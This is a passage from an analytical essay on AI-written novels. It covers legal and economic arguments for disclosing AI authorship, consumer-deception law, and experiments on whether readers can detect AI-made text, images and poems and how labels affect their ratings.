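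He accepts that the law need not protect a preference just because people have it, so he argues separately that human authorship has social value. Through books and films, people work out who they are, develop ethically and take part in politics, and he thinks this depends on an exchange between people. He quotes the novelist Jay Caspian Kang, who wrote that we read "to see the self in another self". If a machine wrote the book and nobody says so, the reader wrongly believes they are in such an exchange.

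Noti-Victor fears that the damage will spread to works made by people. A reader who can't tell which novels have a human author can't approach any novel with confidence, and may come to treat all of them as entertainment products. This gives even people who buy only human-made books a complaint. The argument is less persuasive for readers who want only entertainment, as many buyers of cheap romance presumably do. He doesn't think AI authorship is wrong in itself, and he expects people to enjoy some of the results, but he wants them to be able to choose.

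Publishers have sold ghostwritten books for more than a century without any legal duty to disclose this, which looks like a serious problem for this argument. Noti-Victor replies that AI differs from a ghostwriter because buyers strongly prefer human-made work and regard silence about AI as deceptive. Under his argument about social value, a ghostwriter also differs from a chatbot because the ghostwriter is human, like the reader.

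Buyers' attitudes to AI-made and ghostwritten work differ at most in degree. Anderson (2026), in *What if I told you the ‘AI slop’ debate was over 100*, describes long-standing unease about ghostwriting. Scholars in the mid-twentieth century could use "forgery" and "ghostwriting" interchangeably. When the actress Millie Bobby Brown published a co-written debut novel in 2023, a critic on social media said the ghostwriter's name should be on the cover. If resentment were enough to create a duty to disclose, publishers would have to name ghostwriters too. Many readers would rather not know about the ghostwriter. Literary Hub's *Ghost Writing* traces this habit to people who thought they were receiving written messages from the dead and did not look closely at how the messages arrived.

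The appeal to shared humanity is stronger for novels than for memoirs. The reader of a ghostwritten novel still responds to a real person's imagination, though not that of the person named on the cover. Someone who buys a film star's memoir is interested in the star. A chatbot working from forty hours of taped interviews might convey as much of her as a ghostwriter would, and the reader would then have little more to complain about than with a ghostwritten memoir.

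Ghostwriters and chatbots also differ in responsibility. Anderson explains that ghostwriters sign a warranty of originality and often take the blame for errors. Kristi Noem, the former US homeland security secretary, blamed hers for a passage in her memoir indicating that she had met Kim Jong Un. A chatbot can't sign a warranty or lose its reputation, though the named author and the publisher remain answerable. High-end ghostwriters also charge fees in the mid-six figures, which limits how many books anyone can produce that way, but this limit didn't apply to Hart's 370 novels.

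One could also accept the comparison with ghostwriting and conclude that ghostwriting is the problem. *The Ethics of AI-Assisted Creative Work*, an essay posted on an online forum, holds that what matters is what the audience was told about a work's origin. By that standard, hiding a ghostwriter can be wrong too, and the fact that the law tolerates it doesn't show that it is harmless.

### Preferences about how things are made

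Noti-Victor's argument depends on lawmakers protecting preferences about how a product is made, which lawmakers in the United States have mostly refused to do. Kysar (2004), in *Preferences for Processes*, calls the idea behind this refusal the process/product distinction. Manufacturers generally have to disclose risks and other features of the product itself, but not how they made it. The main exception is that the country of origin must be disclosed for imported goods.

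Kysar cites a 1924 Supreme Court case about 95 barrels of vinegar labelled as apple cider vinegar but made from dried apples soaked in water. The Court said that the method of manufacture, considered apart from the product, "is not material", and that the statute didn't require anyone to disclose it. It still condemned the barrels because the label misled buyers, whether or not vinegar from dried apples was any worse. A seller of AI novels can rely on this ruling to say nothing about how they were written, but it could count against a seller who puts "written by a human" on the cover.

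Supporters of the process/product distinction think buyers often misunderstand production methods, as some experts believe they do with genetically modified food, and so make choices they would regret. They worry that companies will exploit fears about these methods to keep out competitors or foreign goods. They also object that compulsory labels interfere with sellers' freedom of speech. In 1996 a US appeals court blocked a Vermont law that required labels for milk from cows treated with a growth hormone, because it thought consumer curiosity too weak a reason to compel speech. A law requiring AI labels on novels could meet the same objection.

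Kysar replies that these worries assume too narrow a view of why people care. A reader might refuse AI novels to discourage publishers from selling them, in which case it matters whether she has her facts right, for example about AI novels costing writers their jobs. But she might instead want her shopping to express her views, or think it wrong to buy such books whatever the consequences. No economic study could show that either of those motives is mistaken, and regulators don't normally make people justify their tastes. Kysar cites the remark that a slice of pie known to be stolen is not the same good as a similar slice received as a gift.

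He also finds it circular to judge disclosure rules by what people buy, because what they buy depends on what they know. Purchases made in ignorance can't show that the missing information is unimportant. Hart's sales, for example, don't show that her readers don't mind AI, and neither does the lack of complaints, since readers who don't know she used AI can't complain about it.

He argues that if governments rely on markets to reveal what people value, they should let people see what they are choosing. Someone who thinks the future of writers' jobs should be decided through politics can reject that premise. In a Federal Trade Commission speech, Mufarrige (2026) objected to too much disclosure because details of internal combustion would overwhelm and confuse car buyers. That seems a good reason not to print a book's prompt history on the back cover, but readers could understand a label such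 as "AI wrote the text of this novel".

### A market in which nobody can tell

George Akerlof's 1970 paper on the market for "lemons", or bad used cars, explains how uncertainty about quality can drive good products off the market. The same reasoning applies to novels if buyers care who or what wrote them. Suppose buyers value a human-made novel at 10 and an AI-made one at 6, and half the novels on sale are of each kind. Sellers know which is which, but buyers know only the proportions, so they will pay at most the average, 8, for any novel.

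Suppose also that a human writer needs 9 per copy to make the work worthwhile, while an AI-made copy costs its seller 1. At a price of 8, the writers lose 1 on every copy and leave. Buyers realise that only AI-made novels remain, and the price falls to 6. Every human-made copy was worth 1 more to a buyer than it cost the writer, so the market has lost 50 trades that each created a gain of 1. The AI-made copies still sell, and each creates a gain of 5.

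Nobody is deceived at the end, since buyers pay 6 for books they value at 6. Writers lose, and so does any reader who would have paid, say, 9.50 for a human-made novel but can no longer find one.

With a reliable label, human-made novels can sell for up to 10, so the writers return and the 50 lost trades resume. AI-made novels sell for 6, as they did after the writers left, so their sellers earn less because of the label only if it is introduced while buyers are still paying 8. The label doesn't have to be perfect. If one labelled book in ten were secretly AI-made, a labelled copy would still be worth 9.60 on average, and the writers could stay until the share of fakes reached a quarter. A sticker that any seller can print for free would achieve nothing, because every seller would use it. The label must also cost less than 1 per copy, or it would use up the whole gain.

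These results depend heavily on the numbers. If only a fifth of the novels were AI-made, the average value would be 9.20 and no writer would leave. Writers would also stay if readers valued AI-made novels at 8.50, although better models won't close the gap in value if readers dislike machine authorship as such. Writers differ in the lowest price they would accept, and if half of them would write for 7, only the other half would leave and the price would settle at about 7.33.

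The assumption that nobody can tell is too strong for established novelists, whose readers may have followed them for decades. Akerlof noted that guarantees and brand names can help keep good products on sale. But a car buyer discovers a lemon after a few months, whereas a reader may never discover who wrote a book, so a dishonest seller's reputation may never suffer. The effect on novels would be slow because the writer's 9 mostly covers the months spent writing, not the cost of another copy. Finished books would stay on sale, and the loss would be novels that were never written. Only sales data can show whether books without AI text are already losing revenue.

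In Akerlof's model, buyers are suspicious, but many real buyers may not be. If they assume that every novel is human-made, they pay 10 for each. Human writers then stay in business, but buyers pay 4 more for each AI-made copy than they would if they knew its origin, or 200 more in all. Trusting buyers therefore bear the cost, which shifts to human writers as buyers become suspicious.

### When silence counts as deception

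The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has authority over deceptive business practices. According to the Association of National Advertisers (ANA, 2025), an advertisement is deceptive if what it says or leaves out would probably mislead reasonable buyers in that situation. The claim or omission must also be material, meaning it is likely to affect what buyers do.

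A chatbot's novel is sold with a false claim if it is labelled "written by a human" or comes with an invented biography about years of drafting. Disclosing the AI use on the copyright page wouldn't fix this. *FTC Regulations on AI Promotional Advertising of Live Events* notes that a disclosure must be clear and conspicuous, and that it can qualify a claim but can't cure a false one.

Showing materiality requires evidence, and what people say they care about may be poor evidence. At the New York panel, the law professor Chris Cotropia described an experiment in which researchers persuaded three drugstores in Washington, DC, to vary the shelf tags on the same patented products, so that some said "patented" and others only "product". Sales hardly differed. In an online version, people thought the patented products were more innovative but were no more willing to buy them. Authorship probably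 matters more to readers than patents do to drugstore customers, but a regulator would have to show that it does.

A seller's silence is harder for a regulator to challenge than a false claim. In 1984, the FTC ruled on a case against International Harvester, which hadn't properly warned farmers that hot fuel could spurt from its tractors. It said that a seller deceives by telling a half-truth, or by staying quiet when the product's appearance or the circumstances of the sale imply something false. Otherwise, failing to mention a fact isn't deceptive, though it may be unfair. By this standard, selling an AI-made novel without disclosing how it was made is deceptive only if the name on the cover implies that a person wrote the text.

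Sayyed (2026), in comments published by the think tank TechFreedom, stresses that the FTC can't simply assume an advertisement makes an implied claim. If the claim isn't evident from the advertisement, the agency needs outside evidence that reasonable consumers understand it that way. A survey of book buyers could supply this evidence. Sayyed was objecting to a proposed FTC statement on AI, which reasons that AI companies implicitly promise the best output their systems can produce. If the FTC is willing to find that promise in a chatbot, it might also find an implied promise of human authorship on a book cover.

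EU consumer law gives buyers a somewhat better starting point. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 prohibits traders from misleading consumers about a product's main characteristics, including its method of manufacture. It also prohibits them from omitting material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, if the omission is likely to lead that consumer to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. A court would have to decide, for example, whether the average buyer of a romance novel would still have bought it knowing that a chatbot wrote it. Newer labelling laws, such as the EU's AI Act, impose separate duties.

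Noti-Victor suggests that the FTC could pursue sellers whose omissions materially mislead buyers, without requiring everyone to disclose AI use. The agency had not pursued hidden AI authorship when he wrote, according to The Regulatory Review's *Uncovering Hidden AI in Commercial Artwork* (2026).

The closest case concerned Rytr, an AI writing service that could produce customer reviews. The FTC accused the company of unfairness because the service was likely to flood the market with reviews that readers couldn't tell from real ones, National Law Review reports. The FTC's order banned Rytr from selling a service dedicated to such reviews. Commissioner Andrew Ferguson dissented because the complaint didn't identify a single published review or allege that Rytr had misled anyone (National Law Review). In December 2025, with Ferguson as chairman, the FTC set the order aside. A novelist's readers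 would have a stronger case in one respect, because the seller of the novel deals with them directly.

### Work sold under a real artist's name

The false name on an AI-made work sometimes belongs to a real person. In 2023 the New York artist Tomer Hanuka found 400 images in his style for sale under his name on a marketplace for NFTs, which are tradable digital tokens. Geddes argues in *The New Art Forgers* that an artist in this position has no good remedy in US law. Copyright protects particular works, not styles, and most of the AI images aren't similar enough to any one original to infringe. The few legal rights to be credited as an author don't help either, because they apply to specific works.

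Trademark law offers only a limited alternative. It forbids a "false designation of origin", but the Supreme Court read that phrase narrowly in *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003), where a company had copied an old television series whose copyright had lapsed and sold it as its own. The Court held that "origin" refers to whoever produced the physical goods, and said that the word shouldn't cover matters "typically of no consequence to purchasers". It considered the argument that book buyers care more about the author than the printer, but rejected it because protecting authorship this way would create a "mutant copyright", giving people control over material that copyright law had left free.

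At the New York panel, the law professor Rebecca Tushnet explained that courts have since refused to treat authorship as a characteristic of a physical product in false advertising cases. A company can still sue over a claim about legal rights that also implies something about the product itself. A court let a competitor of the shoe company Crocs argue that Crocs had suggested its material had a special quality by calling it "patented". A novelist suing a rival over hidden AI use would have to make a similar argument about the text.

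Geddes wants Congress to overturn *Dastar* so that artists can sue when somebody sells AI work as theirs. Her example is Kim Jung Gi, a South Korean illustrator who died in October 2022. Three days later, a French developer released a model trained on his drawings. She argues that the developer could sell its output as undiscovered works by Kim, leaving his estate and the buyers without a remedy. That seems too pessimistic, at least about the buyers, who could sue for ordinary fraud. Noti-Victor also thinks that trademark law and the right of publicity, which protects a person's identity from commercial use, can cover some imitations of an artist's voice or likeness.

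Her proposal would let imitators copy an artist's style as long as they don't attach the artist's name to the result. Geddes (2026) warns elsewhere that treating works as harmful merely because they resemble earlier ones would dangerously restrict new creative work. The proposal would help Hanuka but not the readers of a novel whose author never existed, because no real artist could bring the claim.

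### The case for leaving sellers alone

A sceptic can use the figures from the lemons model to argue against labels. Suppose that readers who believe every novel is human-made actually get 10 worth of enjoyment from an AI-made one. Telling them the truth reduces that to 6, a loss of 200 across 50 copies. It also restores no lost trades, because the human writers never left the market. The readers aren't worse off overall, since the price also falls by 4, but the sellers lose and nobody gains.

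One reply to the sceptic is that enjoyment based on a false belief shouldn't count in full, which returns to Nagel's claim that a betrayal can harm people who never discover it. Another is that the belief won't last. By late 2026, newspapers were interviewing authors with hundreds of AI novels, and readers who have seen those interviews may start to value books less even when people wrote them, an effect the sceptic's calculation leaves out.

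The sceptic has a stronger argument about the law, which has rarely required sellers to describe their methods. That justifies silence where buyers make no particular assumption but, as the vinegar case shows, it doesn't justify false biographies. Copyright's requirement of a human author also gives supporters of disclosure only limited support. *Posthuman Copyright* (Blaszczyk, 2025) argues that human authorship is an ideology that copyright law follows only in name, because the law requires very little human contribution.

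Labels could also entrench a prejudice. A questioner at the panel asked why the Copyright Office should favour the majority's taste over the taste of people who like AI work. Noti-Victor agreed that he was uncomfortable with the Office responding to consumer preferences, and he had already conceded that its rule might make those preferences harder to change. He would rather defend the rule with the science fiction writer Ted Chiang's idea that making art means making choices at every scale, including countless small ones. But that defence gives people who don't share this idea of art no reason to accept the rule.

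Kysar's circularity also applies to compulsory warnings. If purchases made in ignorance can't show that readers are indifferent to AI, purchases made with a warning can't show that readers would have disliked it anyway. A voluntary "human-made" label is less open to this objection, because readers who care could pay for labelled books and nobody would have to mark AI-made books as suspect. It would still put some pressure on AI-made books, since buyers would soon wonder why a book had no label.

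## Experiments on whether people can tell who made a work

Most people do little better than chance when asked to tell AI-made work from human work. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and early 2026 in which people judged text, pictures or voices. In 17 of them, with 2,285 participants, the researchers doubted that people could beat chance. Six studies, with 916 participants, suggested that people could, and in the other seven the researchers took no clear position.

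Some studies reported two results, so Ramos had 34 accuracy figures. Ramos calculated a 95% confidence interval for each, roughly the range of true accuracies that fit the data. Only eight intervals lay entirely above 50%: all three for voices, three of the seven for images and two of the 24 for text. Ramos suggests that listeners can still hear small faults of timing and pitch in synthetic voices, whereas text contains no clues as obvious.

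The gap between text and the rest is probably smaller than these counts suggest. Ramos based each interval on the number of raters rather than the number of judgements they made. Two people who rated applicants to a physical therapy course identified AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, but their interval still includes 50%, as it would for any two raters, even with perfect scores. With eight raters, a study needed about 85% accuracy to exclude 50%, and seven of the text studies had eight raters or fewer. Across the studies of personal statements and academic writing, accuracy weighted by sample size was 58%, which is poor but slightly better than chance.

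The review can't show how well people would recognize work from the models of late 2026, because a study published by early 2026 must have used models from 2025 or before. Ramos's summaries also rarely name the model, and results can differ greatly between models. In one study whose summary does name it, participants spotted 63.7% of the AI images overall, but only 29% of those from the image generator FLUX.1-dev. Newer models probably make the task harder for ordinary readers, although readers may also get better as they see more AI work. Ramos searched a single database, read only the first 1,200 of more than 22,000 search results, and included no study of music, which the streaming service Deezer and the pollster Ipsos have tested outside the review.

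In one small experiment in the review, 21 women held conversations with a partner who might be a person or a chatbot. Accuracy was 85% when the researchers warned them that the partner could be an AI, and 52% without the warning. Detection experiments give every participant this warning by asking whether a human or an AI made something. Someone browsing for a romance novel usually hasn't been warned, so the accuracy figures in this literature may well overstate how well ordinary buyers can tell who made a work.

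### Poems, pictures and detective stories

The most widely reported result comes from a poetry study that Brian Porter and Edouard Machery published in November 2024. They had ChatGPT-3.5, already an old model, write short poems in the styles of ten poets, from Chaucer to the living American poet Dorothea Lasky, and kept the first five for each poet regardless of quality. According to Smithsonian magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare?*, 1,634 participants each read five poems by one of the poets and five imitations, and judged which were which. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026), a study of suspicion in Amazon reviews, gives their accuracy as 46.6%.

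Across more than 16,000 judgements, readers' accuracy was too far below 50% to be due to chance. They had noticed a real difference between the human poems and ChatGPT's imitations but drawn the wrong conclusion from it. The human poem they most often attributed to a machine was T. S. Eliot's "The Boston Evening Transcript", which one reader said made no sense and wasn't written by anyone with feelings. In a second experiment, 696 other people rated poems on 14 qualities, such as rhythm and originality. Those who were told nothing about who wrote the poems rated ChatGPT's higher. Porter and Machery think the imitations were easier to understand, and that readers mistook the difficulty of the real poems for incoherence.

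In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2024) disputes the claim that the study's AI and human poems are indistinguishable. His crude rule attributes a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB. The rule sorts about 88% of the study's poems correctly, and most of the human poems it gets wrong are Shakespeare's own sonnets. Davis thinks readers would have scored very high if they had first seen five labelled examples of each kind. About 90% of the participants read poetry a few times a year or less, and two-thirds didn't know their assigned poet at all, though those with more experience did no better.

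Davis is right that "indistinguishable" is too strong, since the poems differed in ways that are easy to learn to check. But most people who buy a book of poems haven't studied the habits of a particular model. His rule also describes ChatGPT-3.5, and there is no reason to expect it to work on a model from late 2026. Even with training, readers did no better than chance on the more recent digital poet described earlier.

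People did slightly better with pictures. Astral Codex Ten's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* reports on a test that the blog's author, Scott Alexander, set for readers in autumn 2024. The test had 50 pictures, 24 made by people and 26 by image generators, ranging from Renaissance panels to digital fantasy art. The median score among the 11,123 participants was 60%.

Alexander deliberately made the test hard. He excluded AI pictures with garbled text or deformed hands, avoided the glossy style typical of the generator DALL-E, and left out human works with features that generators couldn't manage, such as tangled wrestling poses. He says this makes the test unrepresentative of the AI pictures people normally come across. It may be more relevant to cases where someone passes off AI pictures as human-made, though, because a sensible seller would also discard pictures with obvious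 flaws. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment by Köbis and Mossink in which people's success depended on whether somebody had hand-picked the AI's outputs or taken them at random.

In *Interpretable Text Classification Applied to the Detection of LLM-generated Creative Writing*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) cut 12 detective novels by Agatha Christie and Dorothy L. Sayers into passages of about 100 words and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rewrite each one. They then showed 119 people five pairs of passages each, with an original beside a rewrite, and gave them 90 seconds to pick the AI version. Of the 595 answers, 297 (49.9%) were correct.

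Simple classifiers that look only at which words a passage contains got 93% to 98% right on the same kind of material. GPT-4.1 had replaced plain words with a wider range of synonyms. Where Christie and Sayers wrote "said", it tended to write "remarked" or "responded". It also changed "mon ami" to "my friend" and introduced modern or American usage. The past tense "exited" appeared 61 times in the training rewrites and never in the originals. A single passage contains too few of these changes for most people to notice, but a program that has counted words in thousands of passages can use them together to tell the versions apart.

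The comparison was rather unfair to the human judges. The programs had learned from more than 11,000 labelled passages, while the judges saw no labelled examples, had a minute and a half, and were mostly not native English speakers. A hundred words is also very little to judge from. The novelist Mark Lawrence (2025), who tested readers on very short stories by published authors and by AI, thinks AI does best on short pieces and gets much worse as the work gets longer. The experiments above can't confirm this, since none of them used a whole novel.

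### Readers who can tell

Some people are very good at telling whether a person or a model wrote an article. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, hired nine freelancers to read magazine and newspaper articles of under 1,000 words. Each batch had 30 human-written articles and 30 that a model had written from the same titles and subtitles.

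Four of the nine participants rarely or never used chatbots for writing. They labeled 57% of the GPT-4o articles and 52% of the human ones as AI-written, which is little better than chance, yet they rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5. The other five often wrote or edited with chatbots. Without any training or feedback, they caught 93% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 3% of the human ones.

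Russell and colleagues then made the task harder for these five readers. They switched to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then paraphrased GPT-4o's articles, then used o1-pro, a reasoning model that none of the five had encountered. They then compiled the readers' explanations of how they recognized AI writing into a guide and told o1-pro to write articles that avoided the signs it listed. Over all five batches, the majority vote was wrong about one of the 300 articles.

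Some readers did worse individually than the group did by vote. One of the five recognized only a sixth of o1-pro's ordinary articles as AI-written, and none of the disguised ones, because this reader took slang and contractions as signs of a human author and o1-pro often used both. The others looked for different clues. One noticed that a woman called Emily or Sarah appeared in about two-thirds of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude. Another checked whether quotations sounded like speech.

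Five readers are a small sample, and the models date from 2024. Russell and colleagues also recruited four of the five because their backgrounds resembled the best performer's in a first trial. Still, the five stayed accurate across batches of new articles, which luck can't explain. By November 2026, software could do at least as well. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports that leading chatbots, given a simple prompt, rival specialised detectors.

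Experience of AI writing seems to be what helped the freelancers, and knowledge of the subject does not replace it. In Ramos's review, experienced oral surgeons who read full manuscripts from their own field identified the author correctly 54% of the time. University teachers of English as a second language had about a 28% chance of recognising a machine translation, well below what guessing would give. Artistic skill helps a little with pictures. Professional artists averaged 66% on Alexander's test, and those who also hated AI art averaged 68%. Five of the 11,000 people who took it got 49 of the 50 pictures right, which is very unlikely to be luck.

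### Cues that mislead

People who can't tell whether a person or an AI made something often guess from misleading cues. Jakesch and colleagues published the best-known study of this in March 2023, using models that predate GPT-4. Across six experiments, 4,600 participants read short self-introductions and identified the AI-written ones with 50% to 52% accuracy, according to Dibia. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) explains that participants took first-person pronouns and mentions of family as signs of a human writer. Language models can easily produce both, and people relied on these cues so predictably that a model could exploit them.

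People make a similar mistake with faces. Chen and colleagues describe work by Miller and colleagues, who found that people sometimes judge AI-generated faces to be real more often than photographs of actual people. The AI faces looked real because they had the features that people take as signs of a real face. The participants who made the most mistakes were the most confident.

People tend to credit recognisable scenes to humans and abstract art to machines. Alexander's readers were also influenced by period. He had warned them that each style included both human and AI pictures, but they behaved as though 75% of the nineteenth-century pictures were human and only 31% of the digital ones. They judged all the AI-made Impressionist paintings to be human and the only human one, a Gauguin, to be AI. Sixty per cent thought a painting by Ingres was AI-made. Alexander suspects this was because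 the lettering on its temple, which spells "Homer" in Greek, looks like gibberish in English.

Russell and colleagues saw similar errors in the four unreliable readers, who treated any fancy word as a sign of AI. The experienced readers knew the particular words that chatbots overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". The unreliable readers also believed that people write more grammatically than machines, when the reverse is true, and they attributed anything in a neutral tone to AI. These beliefs would have suited the clumsy, impersonal computers of older fiction, but they are wrong about fluent models.

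A seller can use such beliefs by inventing a biography with a husband, two dogs and a rough first draft, which are the cues that Jakesch's participants trusted. The same beliefs hurt careful writers, because a correct and neutral style makes their work look machine-made.

Reliable cues also go out of date. *StoryScope* (2026) looked for more durable ones by comparing human stories with stories that five language models wrote from the same 10,272 prompts. It reports that classifiers could still separate human from AI fiction by its narrative choices after the researchers removed surface style. Overused words and dashes are easier to spot, but a human proofreader like Hart's would take them out first. Even the experienced freelancers sometimes mistook a person's article for AI writing because it contained "delve" or "crucial".

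### Favourites and their supposed makers

People are more likely to think a person made a work when they like it. Chen and colleagues reanalysed the answers to Alexander's test, in which people judged whether pictures were human-made and then named their favourite of the 50. Among the 9,152 people who had judged their favourite, 76.6% called it human-made. Everyone else called the same pictures human-made 54.6% of the time.

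Some people say "human" more readily than others, and some pictures look more human than others, so Chen and colleagues used a regression that gives every respondent and every picture its own baseline. Their main result is that respondents were 22.1 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favourite. Across the test, people called about 52% of pictures human-made. If a picture draws ten points more "human" verdicts than average and a respondent gives five points more than average, that respondent should call the picture human-made about 67% of the time, or about 89% if it is their favourite.

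The association was positive for all 50 pictures, ranging from 5 to 38 points. It was nearly the same whether the favourite was AI-made (21.8 points) or human-made (22.4), so it doesn't come from people recognising real masterpieces. Among the 4,704 respondents who had never seen any of the pictures before, it was 22.6 points. It was as strong among people who said they mainly looked for small errors, such as hands with too many fingers, as among those who said they judged good art to be human.

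Slightly more than half of the favourite pictures were AI-made, a little above the share of AI pictures in the test, so liking a picture did not indicate whether a person or AI had made it.

The association was strongest among the people most hostile to AI art, at 24.8 points, against 16.6 among its strongest admirers. The hostile group was less likely to choose an AI-made favourite (47% against 60%), but 80% of those who did believed that a person had made it, compared with 56% among the admirers. This is partly because the AI pictures they chose also looked human to everybody else, but even on the same pictures they were about nine points more likely to say "human". In all, 37% of the hostile group named an AI picture as their favourite and credited it to a person.

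Participants who disliked AI art scored 63.9% on average, the highest of any opinion group. Yet when their favourite picture was AI-made, they recognised this only 20% of the time. Alexander points out that they need not be deluded, since they may object to the many poor AI pictures online, which he excluded from the test.

Chen and colleagues consider four explanations. People may enjoy a work more once they believe a person made it. They may instead treat their own enjoyment as evidence that a person made it. They may also notice something in the picture, such as an apparent purpose, that makes them both like it and think a person made it. Finally, they may just want their answers to agree, so that after calling a picture human-made they feel some pressure to choose it as their favourite, or the reverse.

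To see whether the order of the questions mattered, Chen and colleagues used ratings of Porter and Machery's poems from 230 people who knew nothing about the authors and had rated each poem before judging who wrote it. Each extra point on a seven-point quality scale was associated with a rise of 11.5 percentage points in the chance of a "human" verdict, and the rise was almost the same for real poems and imitations. So the pattern doesn't depend on people choosing a favourite from works they have already called human. Chamberlain and colleagues had earlier shown 65 people 60 images, varied which question came first, and found that the order made no difference.

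That doesn't rule out a wish for consistency, which would link the answers in either order. Nor does it prove that pleasure came first, since readers may form a hunch about the author while still reading and write down their rating afterwards. Two findings fit the idea that belief changes enjoyment. The association was strong among people hostile to AI art, and in the poetry experiment readers rated a poem 0.89 points higher when they themselves believed a human wrote it, about the same as the 0.81 points that a label naming a human poet added in the other groups. There is also some support for the idea that people use their pleasure as evidence. Admirers of AI art presumably have less bias against it, but they still showed an association two-thirds as strong. A few respondents also gave this reason outright, saying for example that a picture seemed to have artistic vision.

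The data can rule out only the version of the third explanation in which people respond to something unique to human art. If that were true, the association should disappear for AI-made favourites. People could still be responding to a sense of purpose that both human-made and AI-made pictures can evoke.

Chen and colleagues propose an experiment that could distinguish between the first two explanations. Studies have found that people in a good mood report being happier with their lives, but not when somebody points out what caused the mood. A researcher could similarly make people enjoy a picture for an irrelevant reason, such as pleasant music, and then remind half of them about the music. The reminder should weaken the link between enjoying the picture and believing a person made it if people use pleasure as evidence of a human maker, but change little if the belief causes the pleasure.

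These results all come from readers of one blog, 50 hand-picked pictures and ten poems, and respondents gave their opinion of AI art only after taking the test. Smaller studies have had similar results, however. In *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias toward AI-generated artworks* (2024), viewers who couldn't reliably tell AI images from human ones liked the AI images more, but Chen and colleagues note that they liked an image less the more they suspected it was made by AI.

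This is convenient for someone who passes off AI work as human-made. The customers who like a book best are probably the least inclined to wonder who wrote it, and those who suspect AI wrote it would probably have been dissatisfied anyway. That may help explain why, as Hart says, nobody asks about her creative process.

### What a reader's suspicion is worth

In most of these experiments about half the works were AI-made. The share in a real shop may be quite different, which changes how likely a suspicion is to be correct. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 books in a shop are AI-generated, which is close to the share that Kalau reported for AI-heavy books in Amazon's self-published catalogue. Suppose also that a reader is right 60% of the time about both kinds, like the median participant in Alexander's test. She will suspect 120 of the 200 AI-generated books and 320 of the 800 that people wrote.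 Only 120 of the 440 books she suspects, or about 27%, are AI-generated.

A book the reader suspects has a 27% chance of being AI-generated, up from 20% before she opened it, so almost three in four of her accusations are wrong. Her trust isn't much more informative, because 80 of the 560 books she doesn't suspect, or 14%, are also AI-generated.

If five such readers judge a book independently and all suspect it is AI-generated, there is about a two-in-three chance that they are right. Real readers are less independent, because the same cues mislead them and they read one another's comments. Several matching accusations under a novel are therefore weaker evidence than five independent judgments.

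Readers like the five experienced ones in Russell's study do far better. If 20% of books were AI-generated, nearly nine in ten of the books that one of these readers flagged would be AI-generated, assuming that their skill with articles carries over to books. But if only one in 50 manuscripts a publisher receives were AI-generated, nearly two-thirds of those the same reader flagged would be human-written. A vote among the five would be safer, since it wrongly flagged none of the 150 human-written articles, though 150 articles are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 1% or 2%.

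## Experiments that change the label on a creative work

Readers who wrongly suspect that a chatbot wrote a book may enjoy it less. Researchers use label experiments to measure the effect of such beliefs. They tell randomly chosen participants that a person wrote a story and tell the rest that ChatGPT did. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so a gap between their ratings can be attributed to the label.

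The label may reduce readers' enjoyment, or it may only change the answer they think they should give. The experiment's design affects how easily researchers can tell which. Some researchers show each person only one label. Others have each person rate several works, some labelled human-made and some AI-made, which gives away what the study is about.

### Copies, effort and handmade goods

Newman and Bloom (2012) asked in *Art and authenticity* why people value an original artwork more than an identical duplicate. In five experiments, participants read scenarios in which somebody duplicated an object, such as a painting or a piece of furniture. Much of the original's extra value came from the belief that it was a unique creative act, which Newman and Bloom call performance, and from the artist's physical contact with it, which they call contagion. The idea of performance resembles Dutton's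 theory of art, but Newman and Bloom describe how ordinary people think without arguing that this thinking is right. Contagion can hardly matter for an e-book, since no author has touched it.

In 2004 Justin Kruger and three colleagues proposed that people treat effort as a sign of quality, which they called the effort heuristic. They gave participants different accounts of how much effort had gone into a poem, some paintings, and some medieval arms and armour, and people thought better of the work when they believed it had taken more effort. The evidence is weakest for writing. FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists a 2023 attempt that reproduced the result for paintings but not for the poem. A second attempt with the poem gave mixed results. *Of great art and untalented artists* (2008) also found that people draw different conclusions from effort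 if someone has just suggested to them that good art takes talent. A reader who believes this may not think less of a poem because a chatbot wrote it in seconds.

Shoppers often prefer handmade goods, and effort doesn't fully explain this. *Consumers value handmade products* (2015), a press release, describes four studies in which Christoph Fuchs, Martin Schreier and Stijn van Osselaer found that the word "handmade" made products more attractive. They concluded that customers see the product as "literally imbued with love", an explanation that held up when they controlled for effort, quality, uniqueness, authenticity and pride. The preference was stronger for gifts to loved ones than to more distant people. In *The Mind in the Object*, Kreuzbauer, King and Basu propose that people value both handmade goods and originals because somebody's expression has taken physical form in them. This suggests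 that an AI label should do more harm where readers want contact with a person than where they want a competent product.

### Sixteen experiments on creative writing

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) reports the largest set of label experiments on creative writing, with 16 online experiments and 27,491 participants between March 2023 and June 2024. The researchers registered their plan for each experiment before collecting the data. Participants read a short poem or story, were told that either an AI tool or a person had written it, and rated qualities such as creativity and enjoyment. In 15 of the experiments, ChatGPT had written the texts, using its early 2023 version at first and GPT-4 later. The supposed human author was usually described only as "a participant in a prior study".

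The AI label lowered ratings by 6.2% on average. *The authenticity penalty*, a summary for publishers, adds that the drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 16 experiments, with a Cohen's d of 0.24. Cohen's d is the difference between the two groups' average ratings divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely ratings vary. Psychologists usually call a value near 0.2 small.

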